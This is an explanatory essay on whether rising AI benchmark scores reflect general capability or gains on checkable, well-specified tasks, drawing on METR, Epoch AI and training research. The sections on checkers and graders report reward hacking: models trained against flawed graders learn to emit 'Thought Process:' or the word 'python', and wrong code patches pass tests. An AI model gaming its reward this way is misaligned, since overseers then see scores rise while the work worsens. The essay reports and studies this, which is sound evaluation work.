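# Do AI-friendly problems explain apparent capability gains? How evaluators separate general improvement from gains on tasks that suit current systems

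## The claim and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fastest on work that people can describe in full and machines can check, such as programming and mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the models still fell short of people on work that needs judgment.

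One explanation for rising test scores is that the published tests consist mostly of tasks that suit AI, and that AI has not become much more capable in general. Another is that its abilities have improved broadly, though its judgment lags behind the rest. An AI proof of a famous theorem fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires stating more exactly what each predicts.

### Benchmarks and general capability

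A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models, with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Its results can affect funding for AI research and interest in the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on which the best AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a decades-long slump in research funding. In 2012 a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification test, and interest returned.

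Evaluators cannot try a model on every input it might meet, so they test it on a sample and generalize from the results. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls such tests "epistemic proxies", meaning that people take a high score as evidence about situations outside the test. Whether the sample justifies such conclusions is a question of construct validity, a term used in psychology, where researchers have long had to test for things they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. One part of it, content validity, is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of that phenomenon. A medical exam consisting entirely of multiple-choice questions on anatomy could have poor content validity even if none of the questions were bad.

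Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers tend to report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, treating a good score on a mathematics test as a general ability to reason mathematically.

General capability means ability that shows across many kinds of task, including kinds that the developer did not train for. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give the idea a mathematical form. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a whole environment of tasks. For a finite list of tasks that comes to

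G(M) = Σ q(t) × f(M, t)

where f(M, t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and q(t) is the weight of that task in the environment, with all the weights adding up to 1. A benchmark covers only some of the tasks in the sum. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an engineer who must build a robot for handball, badminton and polo, but who assumes that handball and badminton are the tasks that matter. The robot excels at those and fails at polo.

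The definition does not assume that the model contains a hidden quantity called intelligence, but it does require the evaluator to choose the weights. The weights describe the target population, which is the full set of tasks the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. Someone asking whether AI can take over AI research will choose different weights from someone interested in office work, so the same benchmark may be useful to one and misleading to the other.

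### The argument in three premises

An AI-friendly task has features that help current AI systems more than they help people, such as a quick automatic check, a complete written specification and little need for outside context.

1. Reported gains come mostly from AI-friendly tasks.
2. The features of those tasks, and not wider ability, account for the gains.
3. Gains on other tasks are much smaller.

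Conclusion: headline results overstate general improvement.

Premise one has good support, partly because benchmark designers deliberately select such tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) tells them to accept only tasks whose solutions a program can check almost without error. Its rule of thumb is that a task description is complete if two experts could each write a checking program from it and any solution that passed one program would pass the other. Its example of a task to reject is "make this game more fun". This restriction is reasonable, since nobody can reproduce scores from a vague scoring rule, but it also excludes a great deal of ordinary work.

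According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR made its tasks self-contained and well-specified to be fair to both people and AI agents, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

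Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that most benchmarks so far have used fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports. The exceptions it names include the Remote Labor Index, in which people grade AI work on real freelance projects, and a café that an AI agent owns and runs. Some of the largest published gains come from narrow tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites rises within one year of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks.

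All of this, including premise one, applies only to tasks that people have measured. Other tasks may have improved just as much.

Premise two makes a causal claim, which is harder to establish, but it has a plausible mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest where a program can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found a clear speed-up on three. The best fit was a split between older models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch AI warned that the three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, which laboratories have deliberately targeted and where reinforcement learning is easy to apply, so other work may not have seen the same speed-up.

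The timing does not isolate a cause, though, because developers also gave models more computing power to use while answering over the same few months. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, even though it scores models on working code, which a program can check. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The test also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to rule out a change that the analysis missed. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that automatic checking is enough by itself to produce fast gains.

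Existing benchmarks provide the least evidence about premise three because they contain so few of the relevant tasks. Epoch AI treats the question as open in its list of big questions, noting that models have improved on some tests far from anything they plausibly trained on, but that it is less clear how far this improvement extends to tasks that are hard to check.

The conclusion follows by arithmetic from premises one and three. If benchmarks contain too many AI-friendly tasks, and other tasks have improved much less, then the average gain on the benchmarks must exceed the average gain across the target population, whatever the cause. Premise two matters for prediction. If the features of the tasks drive the gains, one should expect the gains not to extend to tasks without those features, and another year of rising benchmark scores would not change that expectation.

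Premise two could also be true and premise three false. Companies might improve models one field at a time, with separate training data for each, and cover so many fields that performance rises nearly everywhere. Headline results would then fairly reflect the improvement, even though no single wider ability caused it.

### An overstated level or an overstated trend

Benchmarks could overstate either AI's level of performance or its rate of improvement. The weak version of the claim is that, at any given date, AI performs worse on the target population of tasks than the benchmarks suggest. The strong version is that the rapid improvement is itself an artefact of the benchmark tasks, and that AI is improving slowly or hardly at all on other tasks.

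Much of the dispute concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if the best systems could complete software tasks of about an hour. Its answer was largely that models lack context. A model asked to reply to a message about a job, for example, does not know whether the recipient wants the job or what is on their calendar. Epoch AI took a position close to the weak version of the claim. It accepted that METR had found exponential improvement on the kinds of task that software benchmarks capture, and advised readers to put more weight on the horizon's doubling time, then seven months, than on its current length.

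Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, defends a position much closer to the strong one. He argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. His evidence includes workplace figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work. The benchmark horizons are projected rather than measured, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than the tasks. A cleaner comparison would test the same models on both benchmark tasks and real work.

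Suppose an evaluator does this for eight months. The numbers here are invented. On tidy tasks, which have clear instructions and an automatic check, the best model's time horizon rises from 8 hours to 32. On messy tasks, which have neither, it starts at 20 minutes. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| | Start | After eight months | Doubling time | Tidy horizon divided by messy horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
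| Tidy tasks | 8 hours | 32 hours | 4 months | – |
| Messy tasks, if they keep pace | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 4 months | 24 at the start, 24 at the end |
| Messy tasks, if they lag | 20 minutes | 28 minutes | about 16½ months | 24 at the start, about 69 at the end |

The level gap is the difference at one date between performance on AI-friendly tasks and on other tasks. At the start it is a factor of 24, so anyone who read "8 hours" as a statement about all work would be badly wrong. The trend gap is the difference between how fast the two kinds improve. If messy tasks reach 80 minutes, there is no trend gap. In that case, the weak version of the claim is true, the strong version is false, and the constant factor of 24 amounts to a constant delay. At one doubling every four months, messy tasks reach the same level as tidy tasks about 18 months later.

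If the model reaches only 28 minutes on messy tasks, the length it can handle has grown by 40% there while quadrupling on tidy tasks. This large trend gap greatly changes the forecast. At the faster pace, the model would reach 8-hour messy tasks about ten months after the end of the comparison, but at the slower pace it would need more than five and a half years. Both forecasts begin from the same starting point, so a single measurement of the level gap, however careful, cannot show which is right.

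Even in the slow outcome, some of the improvement is not due to the choice of tidy tasks. The strong version can be true to different degrees, and a flat 20 minutes would be the extreme case.

The example also depends on a choice of scale. Measured by subtraction, tidy tasks gained 24 hours and messy tasks gained at most one, which looks like a trend gap even though both quadrupled. Ratios are the natural comparison for anyone who thinks in doubling times, but the data don't show that they are the right one. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that a higher score usually means a better model, but equal steps in a score need not be equal steps in ability. No known measure of AI capability has a unit that stays the same size all the way up, as a degree Celsius does. A trend gap between two benchmarks may therefore reflect how the benchmarks space out their questions,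 particularly when one of them is nearly solved. Time horizons ease the problem by putting both kinds of task on one scale of human working time, though an extra hour need not add the same difficulty to each.

### Two other reasons why scores rise

People often confuse the claim about AI-friendly tasks with a complaint about contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Contamination is common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey that found that substantial overlap between training and test data had inflated scores across popular benchmarks. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the decision to leakage into training data and flaws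 in the tests that graded the answers.

A contaminated score is an inaccurate measure of even the narrow skill that the benchmark covers. Evaluators can detect contamination by writing new questions of the same kind, because a model that had merely seen the old answers will do worse on them. A model that has become good only at AI-friendly tasks will do just as well on the new questions, and its weakness will appear only when the kind of task changes. Removing the benchmark's answers from the training data would therefore not affect the three-premise argument.

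Gains can also come from elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and surrounding software that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. If the same model scores higher once it can run its code and try again, the gain comes from the set-up. Evaluators can test for this by varying the set-up while holding the model and tasks fixed. METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its evaluation software at the same time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the resulting shifts in its estimates mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random noise, and only a small share to the software.

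The two can interact, however. Extra attempts help most when the model gets feedback that an attempt has failed, and AI-friendly tasks usually provide that feedback. Epoch AI raises the possibility that more computing power keeps improving results on such tasks long after it has stopped helping on work that is harder to check. A set-up that allows more attempts or computing power could then widen a trend gap without any change in the model.

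### Narrow gains are still gains

Improvement on AI-friendly tasks can be real even if all three premises are true. Chess is the clearest example. Epoch AI's 2025 essay repeats researcher Tamay Besiroglu's point that a time-horizon chart for chess would have made computers of the early 1990s appear capable of tasks lasting hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, as the essay notes, but the computers did play that well. It would have been a mistake to infer that they could do a day's work at anything else.

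Programming and mathematics matter far more to the economy and to science than chess does, so a narrow gain there can be very valuable. In the invented example, a company with a supply of tidy 32-hour jobs can hand over work that was out of reach eight months earlier, whether or not the model has improved at messy jobs. The boundary between tidy and messy work can also move. Epoch AI points out that automation has historically required people to reorganise how they work. A manager can make a messy task tidier by writing down its unwritten requirements and building an automatic check for the result. After that human work, the model can do more of the company's work without having improved.

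## What makes a task suit current AI systems

A manager can make a job more AI-friendly by writing down its unwritten requirements, which specify what the model should produce, and by building an automatic check, which shows whether the model has succeeded. Many jobs have only one of these, so it helps to consider the features of an AI-friendly task separately.

### Seven features

Researchers discuss how easily an answer can be checked more than any other feature. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but little time to check. By contrast, it takes a second to propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does them good.

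Feedback is fast when the result arrives soon after the attempt. A programmer who runs faulty code sees an error message within seconds, while a researcher who picks a new direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good one. Newsroom America gives picking a research direction as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is hard to apply. Feedback can also be easy to produce but slow to arrive. Scoring an election forecast takes almost no work, but nobody can do it before the election.

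A task is completely specified if its instructions settle what counts as a good result. A request for a drop-in replacement for an existing program comes close, because the old program's behaviour determines most of what the new one should do. A request to make a company's website more appealing doesn't come close, because it leaves open what counts as appealing.

Tacit context is what experienced workers know and nobody has written down. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on five real issues from METR's own code. The easiest issue for the code's maintainers was writing simple comments in ten files, which took them less than five minutes. The models failed at it in all 30 runs. They had knowledge of the tools involved but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. They consistently completed another issue, which required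 adding a missing step that creates a folder. METR's outside contractors, who also lacked context, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

Current systems also work best in text and code. Most tasks in METR's main collection need no vision, because models were relatively better at text, and an AI can solve all of them by typing commands. Editing a film, by contrast, depends on judging pictures and sound.

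Easy retries let a worker recover from mistakes. A programmer can usually undo a bad change and run the code again, but a company can't take back an email it has sent to every customer. In two of the METR tasks that models found hardest for their length, they had to guess a hidden function and had to limit how often they tested it.

The last feature is plentiful training examples. The internet holds vast amounts of Python code and very little Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's commentary on a talk by Wei, attributes AI's trouble with translating Tlingit to the difficulty of checking the translations. The scarcity of Tlingit text explains the trouble at least as well, since a bilingual speaker could check a short translation fairly quickly.

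Most of these features also make work easier for people, and intuition is a poor guide to whether they help the model more. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the question vaguer about where to look. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, missed the file because its name was slightly different, and guessed. This comparison covers only one task.

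### METR's sixteen messiness factors

The same METR paper gives the most detailed list of such features. It describes 16 "messiness" factors, features of real work that METR expected to affect AI performance and that its test tasks tend to lack.

| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It represents or comes from real work, and nobody has cut it down to an easier piece |
| Resource limited | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
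| Not easily resettable | The AI would find it hard to return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes available | A less able person with the right background could easily do lasting damage to the score early on |
| Dynamic environment | The surroundings change even if the AI does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the AI's own action caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program cannot do all the scoring |
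| Implicit generalizability required | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account |
| Non-explicit scoring description | The instructions omit scoring details that affect how best to do the task |
| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | An opponent takes advantage of weak play |
| No provided verification mechanism | The AI has no ready-made way to check its answer midway |
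| Real-time coordination | The AI must coordinate with others or run several live processes at once |
| Self-modification required | The AI must change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement required | The AI must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking required | The AI must find out things it could not know beforehand |
| Novel situation | Something unusual about the task causes much of the difficulty |

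A task gets one point for each of 16 factors that applies to it. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The factors "not purely automatic scoring" and "no provided verification mechanism" are easy to confuse. The first concerns how the evaluator grades the finished work, and the second concerns whether the AI can check its answer before submitting it. A program scored every task METR used, but many of those tasks gave the model no way to see its score while it worked.

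Implicit generalizability is the factor closest to what people usually mean by judgment. METR's example is a request to train a good small AI model that reaches a certain accuracy. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment might meet the target but would be too slow to be useful. Difficult counterfactuals make it harder to learn from mistakes. If a computer network sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons, an engineer who has just changed the code can't easily tell whether the change caused a slowdown.

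The list leaves out pictures, sound and scarce training data. It also counts every factor equally, though an active opponent may matter far more than a missing scoring detail. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but METR warns that it chose the factors partly because it thought they would trouble the models of the day. That choice could itself explain some of the difference in performance.

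### How a checker helps in training

Developers used to fine-tune language models mainly on human preferences. People compared answers, and a second model learned to predict which ones they would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual procedure.

The model gets a problem and writes a group of answers, say eight. A program gives each one a score of 1 if it matches the answer key or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then works out how each answer compares with its group:

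advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The developer repeats this over a large set of problems.

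If all eight answers fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail eight times in a row about 85% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies rare successes as the main difficulty of training on verifiable rewards, and noise as the main difficulty of training on human preferences. A task therefore has to be checkable and close enough to what the model can already do that some attempts succeed.

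Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. As evidence, he notes that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But most benchmarks are easy to check, so they include few of the hard-to-check tasks that could disprove the law.

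Real checkers make mistakes. Some reject a correct answer of "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Tests for code tend instead to accept wrong answers. In one study in the survey, a program that searched for flaws looked at a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and for 28.5% of them it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of reward error matters more than how often it happens. Random errors mostly slow learning. One model rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test when experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Another model, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment, the success rate was 85.6% with a sound checker but 0.6% with one that wrongly rewarded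 the word "python".

### How a checker helps at use

A checker can also help after training, because the system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being right and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 200 attempts fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. So the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

A system whose answers are right 2% of the time will nearly always submit a right one if it writes enough answers and a perfect checker picks among them. If it picks one at random instead, it is still right only 2% of the time, however many it has written. A vote among the answers helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

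*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured this difference on competition mathematics. The share of problems for which a small model produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time. In the extreme case, a model with a 2% average could always solve 2 problems in 100 and never solve the others, so 200 attempts at each would still solve only 2%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it should have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It solved 61%, because it almost never got 44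 of the 128 problems right.

An unreliable checker sets a ceiling on success. Suppose the system picks at random among the answers that pass. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar shows that after N independent attempts at a problem the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

which can never exceed a/s. In the example, assume the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Then *a* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.0298, and 200 attempts give about 67% instead of 98%. If the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, the figure falls to 29%. More attempts would make almost no difference in either case.

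Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models wrote a higher proportion of programs that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten. Repeated attempts don't have this problem when a proof checker judges them, because it accepts only valid proofs.

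### Months of easily checked software work

The best-known 2026 version of this argument is *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It considers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on these tasks. That was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected a factor of about 4. He estimated a much shorter horizon at 90% reliability.

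The estimate is a judgment based on demonstrations, including a compiler for the C programming language that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt also ran two large software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He judged that the AI completed 3 to 12 months' worth, though the code quality was low. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he sometimes had to remind the system to keep going.

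Greenblatt argues that AI systems do better on tasks that are easy to check because developers can train on them and the AI can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them. The AI still makes bad decisions, but the tests catch many of them before they do lasting harm. METR's tasks are less suited to this kind of self-testing, even though a program scores them all. Greenblatt therefore distinguishes three kinds of work: work that an AI can check for itself, work that only a developer can check, and work that is hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops most between the first and second.

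Being easy to check was not enough to make a task suit the AI. Greenblatt also gave it a hard research task that was just as easy to check, but whose starting point was already well optimised. The AI made progress that would take a strong professional between a few days and a little over a week. It was bad at finding good ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks AI has poor taste and judgment in many fields, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. If he is right, AI is both weaker on tasks that need taste and judgment and improving more slowly on them, but his evidence is mainly his own experience with the models.

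One reader commented on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, that these tasks are easy to divide up as well as easy to check. A large team of people who knew little about the project could each take one failing test, fix it within a few days and leave. By that standard, the AI's horizon is a few days or a week. The commenter added that such a team, much like AI, would write code that was hard to maintain and full of mistakes in anything the tests did not cover. Greenblatt broadly agreed and accepted that the horizon might be only a few days under that definition, but replied that an AI able to do a large project in week-long pieces could still speed up AI research a lot. Another commenter doubted that the compiler represented a year of human work, since it was over 100,000 times slower than a real one, but accepted that it had replaced more than a month of work.

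Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, partly because he took the results as a sign of greater general ability.

### Chess, proofs, forecasts and design

Friendly features make fast progress possible, but developers still have to train for the task. Chess has almost every friendly feature. The rules are complete, a program can check any move, and millions of games are recorded as text. Yet when *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models, even OpenAI's o3, on its low setting, achieved a rating of only 758, while strong club players reach about 2,000. Machines can certainly learn chess, since specialised programs have beaten the best people for decades. Chess does lack two of the features, because a player can't take back a blunder and the result comes only at the end of the game. Developers may also have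 had little reason to train language models for it. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a talk by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cites the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that skill depends on what laboratories put into training.

A mathematical proof in ordinary prose is fully specified and consists of text, but a specialist may need days to find a gap in it. If the proof is rewritten in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, it can be checked with little effort. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians already do this with AI-written proofs. People must still make sure that the formal statement means what the original problem meant, which Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean cannot confirm. How well a theorem suits current AI systems can therefore depend on the form in which it is written.

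Forecasts can be checked during training but not when the model is in use. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own test from problems that only resemble others with known answers, and forecasting is the second kind. A developer can train a model on old questions, provided the model has not already read what happened. But when the model writes 200 forecasts of next year's inflation, there is no way to pick the best one until next year. Each outcome is also a noisy signal, because an event happening doesn't prove that 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

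A freelance design job is nearly the opposite. The client can often tell at a glance whether a logo is right, but no developer can have that client judge a million training attempts. The work is visual, and the brief leaves out much of the relevant context that the client knows. A program could check the file format, dimensions and spelling, but a logo that passes those checks could still be ugly.

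### Graders for softer work

Developers are turning such partial checks into training signals. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses checks that can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a schedule that puts two meetings in the same room at once is wrong, but one that passes every check may still have a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

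*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) handles requests with no exact checker by having one language model break each request into a checklist and another judge the answer item by item. The model in training can earn partial credit for meeting some of the requirements. *UI-Mate* (2026) extends automatic checking to tasks in graphical programs. It generates tasks together with checkers that must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a finished example, and it tests whether each checker matches the instructions. Cunningham predicts that people in all kinds of knowledge work will start attaching machine-verified checklists to their documents, covering qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.

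Checking answers with an AI grader takes little effort but isn't necessarily reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite research in which language models acting as judges approved answers that consisted only of a colon. When one team trained a model against a judge with a similar weakness, about 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". A developer using such a grader would see scores rise while the model's work got worse.

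Where the graders work, tasks that used to be unfriendly to AI become friendly, so any list of AI-friendly tasks needs a date. If an evaluator comparing systems over time adds a kind of work to the list once AI has become good at it, the remaining tasks will always seem to lag. Keeping the original list avoids this, but by the end of the comparison, systems may have been trained with good graders on some of its "unfriendly" tasks for a year or more.

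## How the choice of tasks can create or hide a gain

Whether reported gains come mostly from AI-friendly tasks, as premise one claims, depends on how people choose benchmark tasks and which results they publish. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of these tasks to occupations in a US government database. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up only 1.4% of the sample and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

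Wang and colleagues think the imbalance arose because benchmark designers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and check. They infer this from the pattern of tasks, and designers' accounts of their own work support it. An occupation is only a rough guide to whether a task suits AI, though, since programmers also get vague requests and some legal questions have clear answers.

### How tasks enter a benchmark

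According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. Grading has been a hard constraint because a test with a thousand questions would need a thousand human judgments for every model. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says human grading was once unthinkably expensive but could make sense for newer tests with few tasks, where a single run may cost tens of thousands of dollars anyway. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected very hard academic questions from experts and banned open-ended ones so that grading could be automatic.

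Designers also look for tasks just beyond current models. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recommends trying a few sample tasks on a current model before building the whole test, and moving to another project if the model solves them. This avoids wasted work, but it affects how quickly scores rise. Every model would score zero on tasks far out of reach, perhaps for years, so those tasks could not show which model was best. Tasks the best model nearly solves are more useful, but they are also the ones the next model is most likely to solve. The resulting gains can be real, but they come from tasks on which fast progress was likely.

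Once the best models all do well on a test, designers and developers tend to move on. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its apparent ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell apart. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in the scores:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

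By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on how the measure treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 questions is treated as if it had 20. If the top model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 88%, saturation is 0.84, which is classed as high. With all 400 questions counted, it is 0.03, which is classed as low. When they made that change across the 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, though the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. They also found more saturation among older benchmarks, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the difference, 54.5% of the oldest against 42.9% of the newest, was not statistically significant.

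Replacing easy questions can make progress look slower. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of its rolling edition of Humanity's Last Exam that replaced some easy questions with harder ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. An unchanged model would probably score lower on the new version, so plotting both versions' scores as one line would understate the gain.

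A change of tasks can also make progress look faster. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes how METR's estimates of the rate of progress rose considerably after it added longer tasks to its time-horizon collection and removed flawed ones. Some of that rise may have been random noise.

### Which results developers publish

*GardenBench* (2026) points out that a company releasing a model can publish only the benchmarks on which the model does well. Most scores for leading models come from their developers, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) says independent checks follow weeks to months later. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

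Evidence that such practices distort the overall picture is weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divided benchmarks created since 2024 into those with a score published by a leading laboratory and those without. If developers were gaming or selecting their results, models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant compared with differences between random groups of benchmarks. The test could still have missed a moderate effect. Both groups could also consist mostly of AI-friendly tasks, in which case comparing them would reveal little about premise one.

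### A weighting example

The mix of tasks in a benchmark can greatly exaggerate a gain, even if every score is accurate and every developer is honest. In an invented example, a new model raises the success rate from 40% to 90% on AI-friendly tasks and from 10% to 15% on other tasks. AI-friendly tasks make up 90% of the benchmark but only 20% of the tasks it is meant to represent. The overall success rate therefore rises by 45.5 percentage points on the benchmark, but would rise by only 14 if the benchmark had the same mix as those tasks.

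| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-friendly tasks | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Other tasks | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Benchmark (90% AI-friendly) | 37% | 82.5% | 45.5 points |
| Target population (20% AI-friendly) | 16% | 30% | 14 points |

The new model solves 90% of AI-friendly tasks and 15% of other tasks. AI-friendly tasks make up 90% of the benchmark but 20% of the target population, so the model's score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 15% = 82.5% on the benchmark and 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30% on the target population. The gain over the earlier model is 50 percentage points on AI-friendly tasks and 5 points on other tasks. If *w* is the share of AI-friendly tasks, the overall gain is 5 + 45*w* points, so a benchmark designer can get any figure from 5 to 50 by changing the mix.

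Changing the mix of tasks can raise a model's score even when the model has not improved. If the AI-friendly share of the test rises from 20% to 90%, the old model's score rises from 16% to 37%.

### Reweighting to a target population

Evaluators can correct for this by scoring each kind of task separately and weighting each score by that kind's share of the target population. To do so, they have to label every task and estimate how common each kind is. Wang and colleagues' employment figures could supply the weights for a question about jobs, and their payroll figures, which multiply employment by salary, could do so for a question about economic value. Neither set of figures measures how many hours people spend on AI-friendly tasks.

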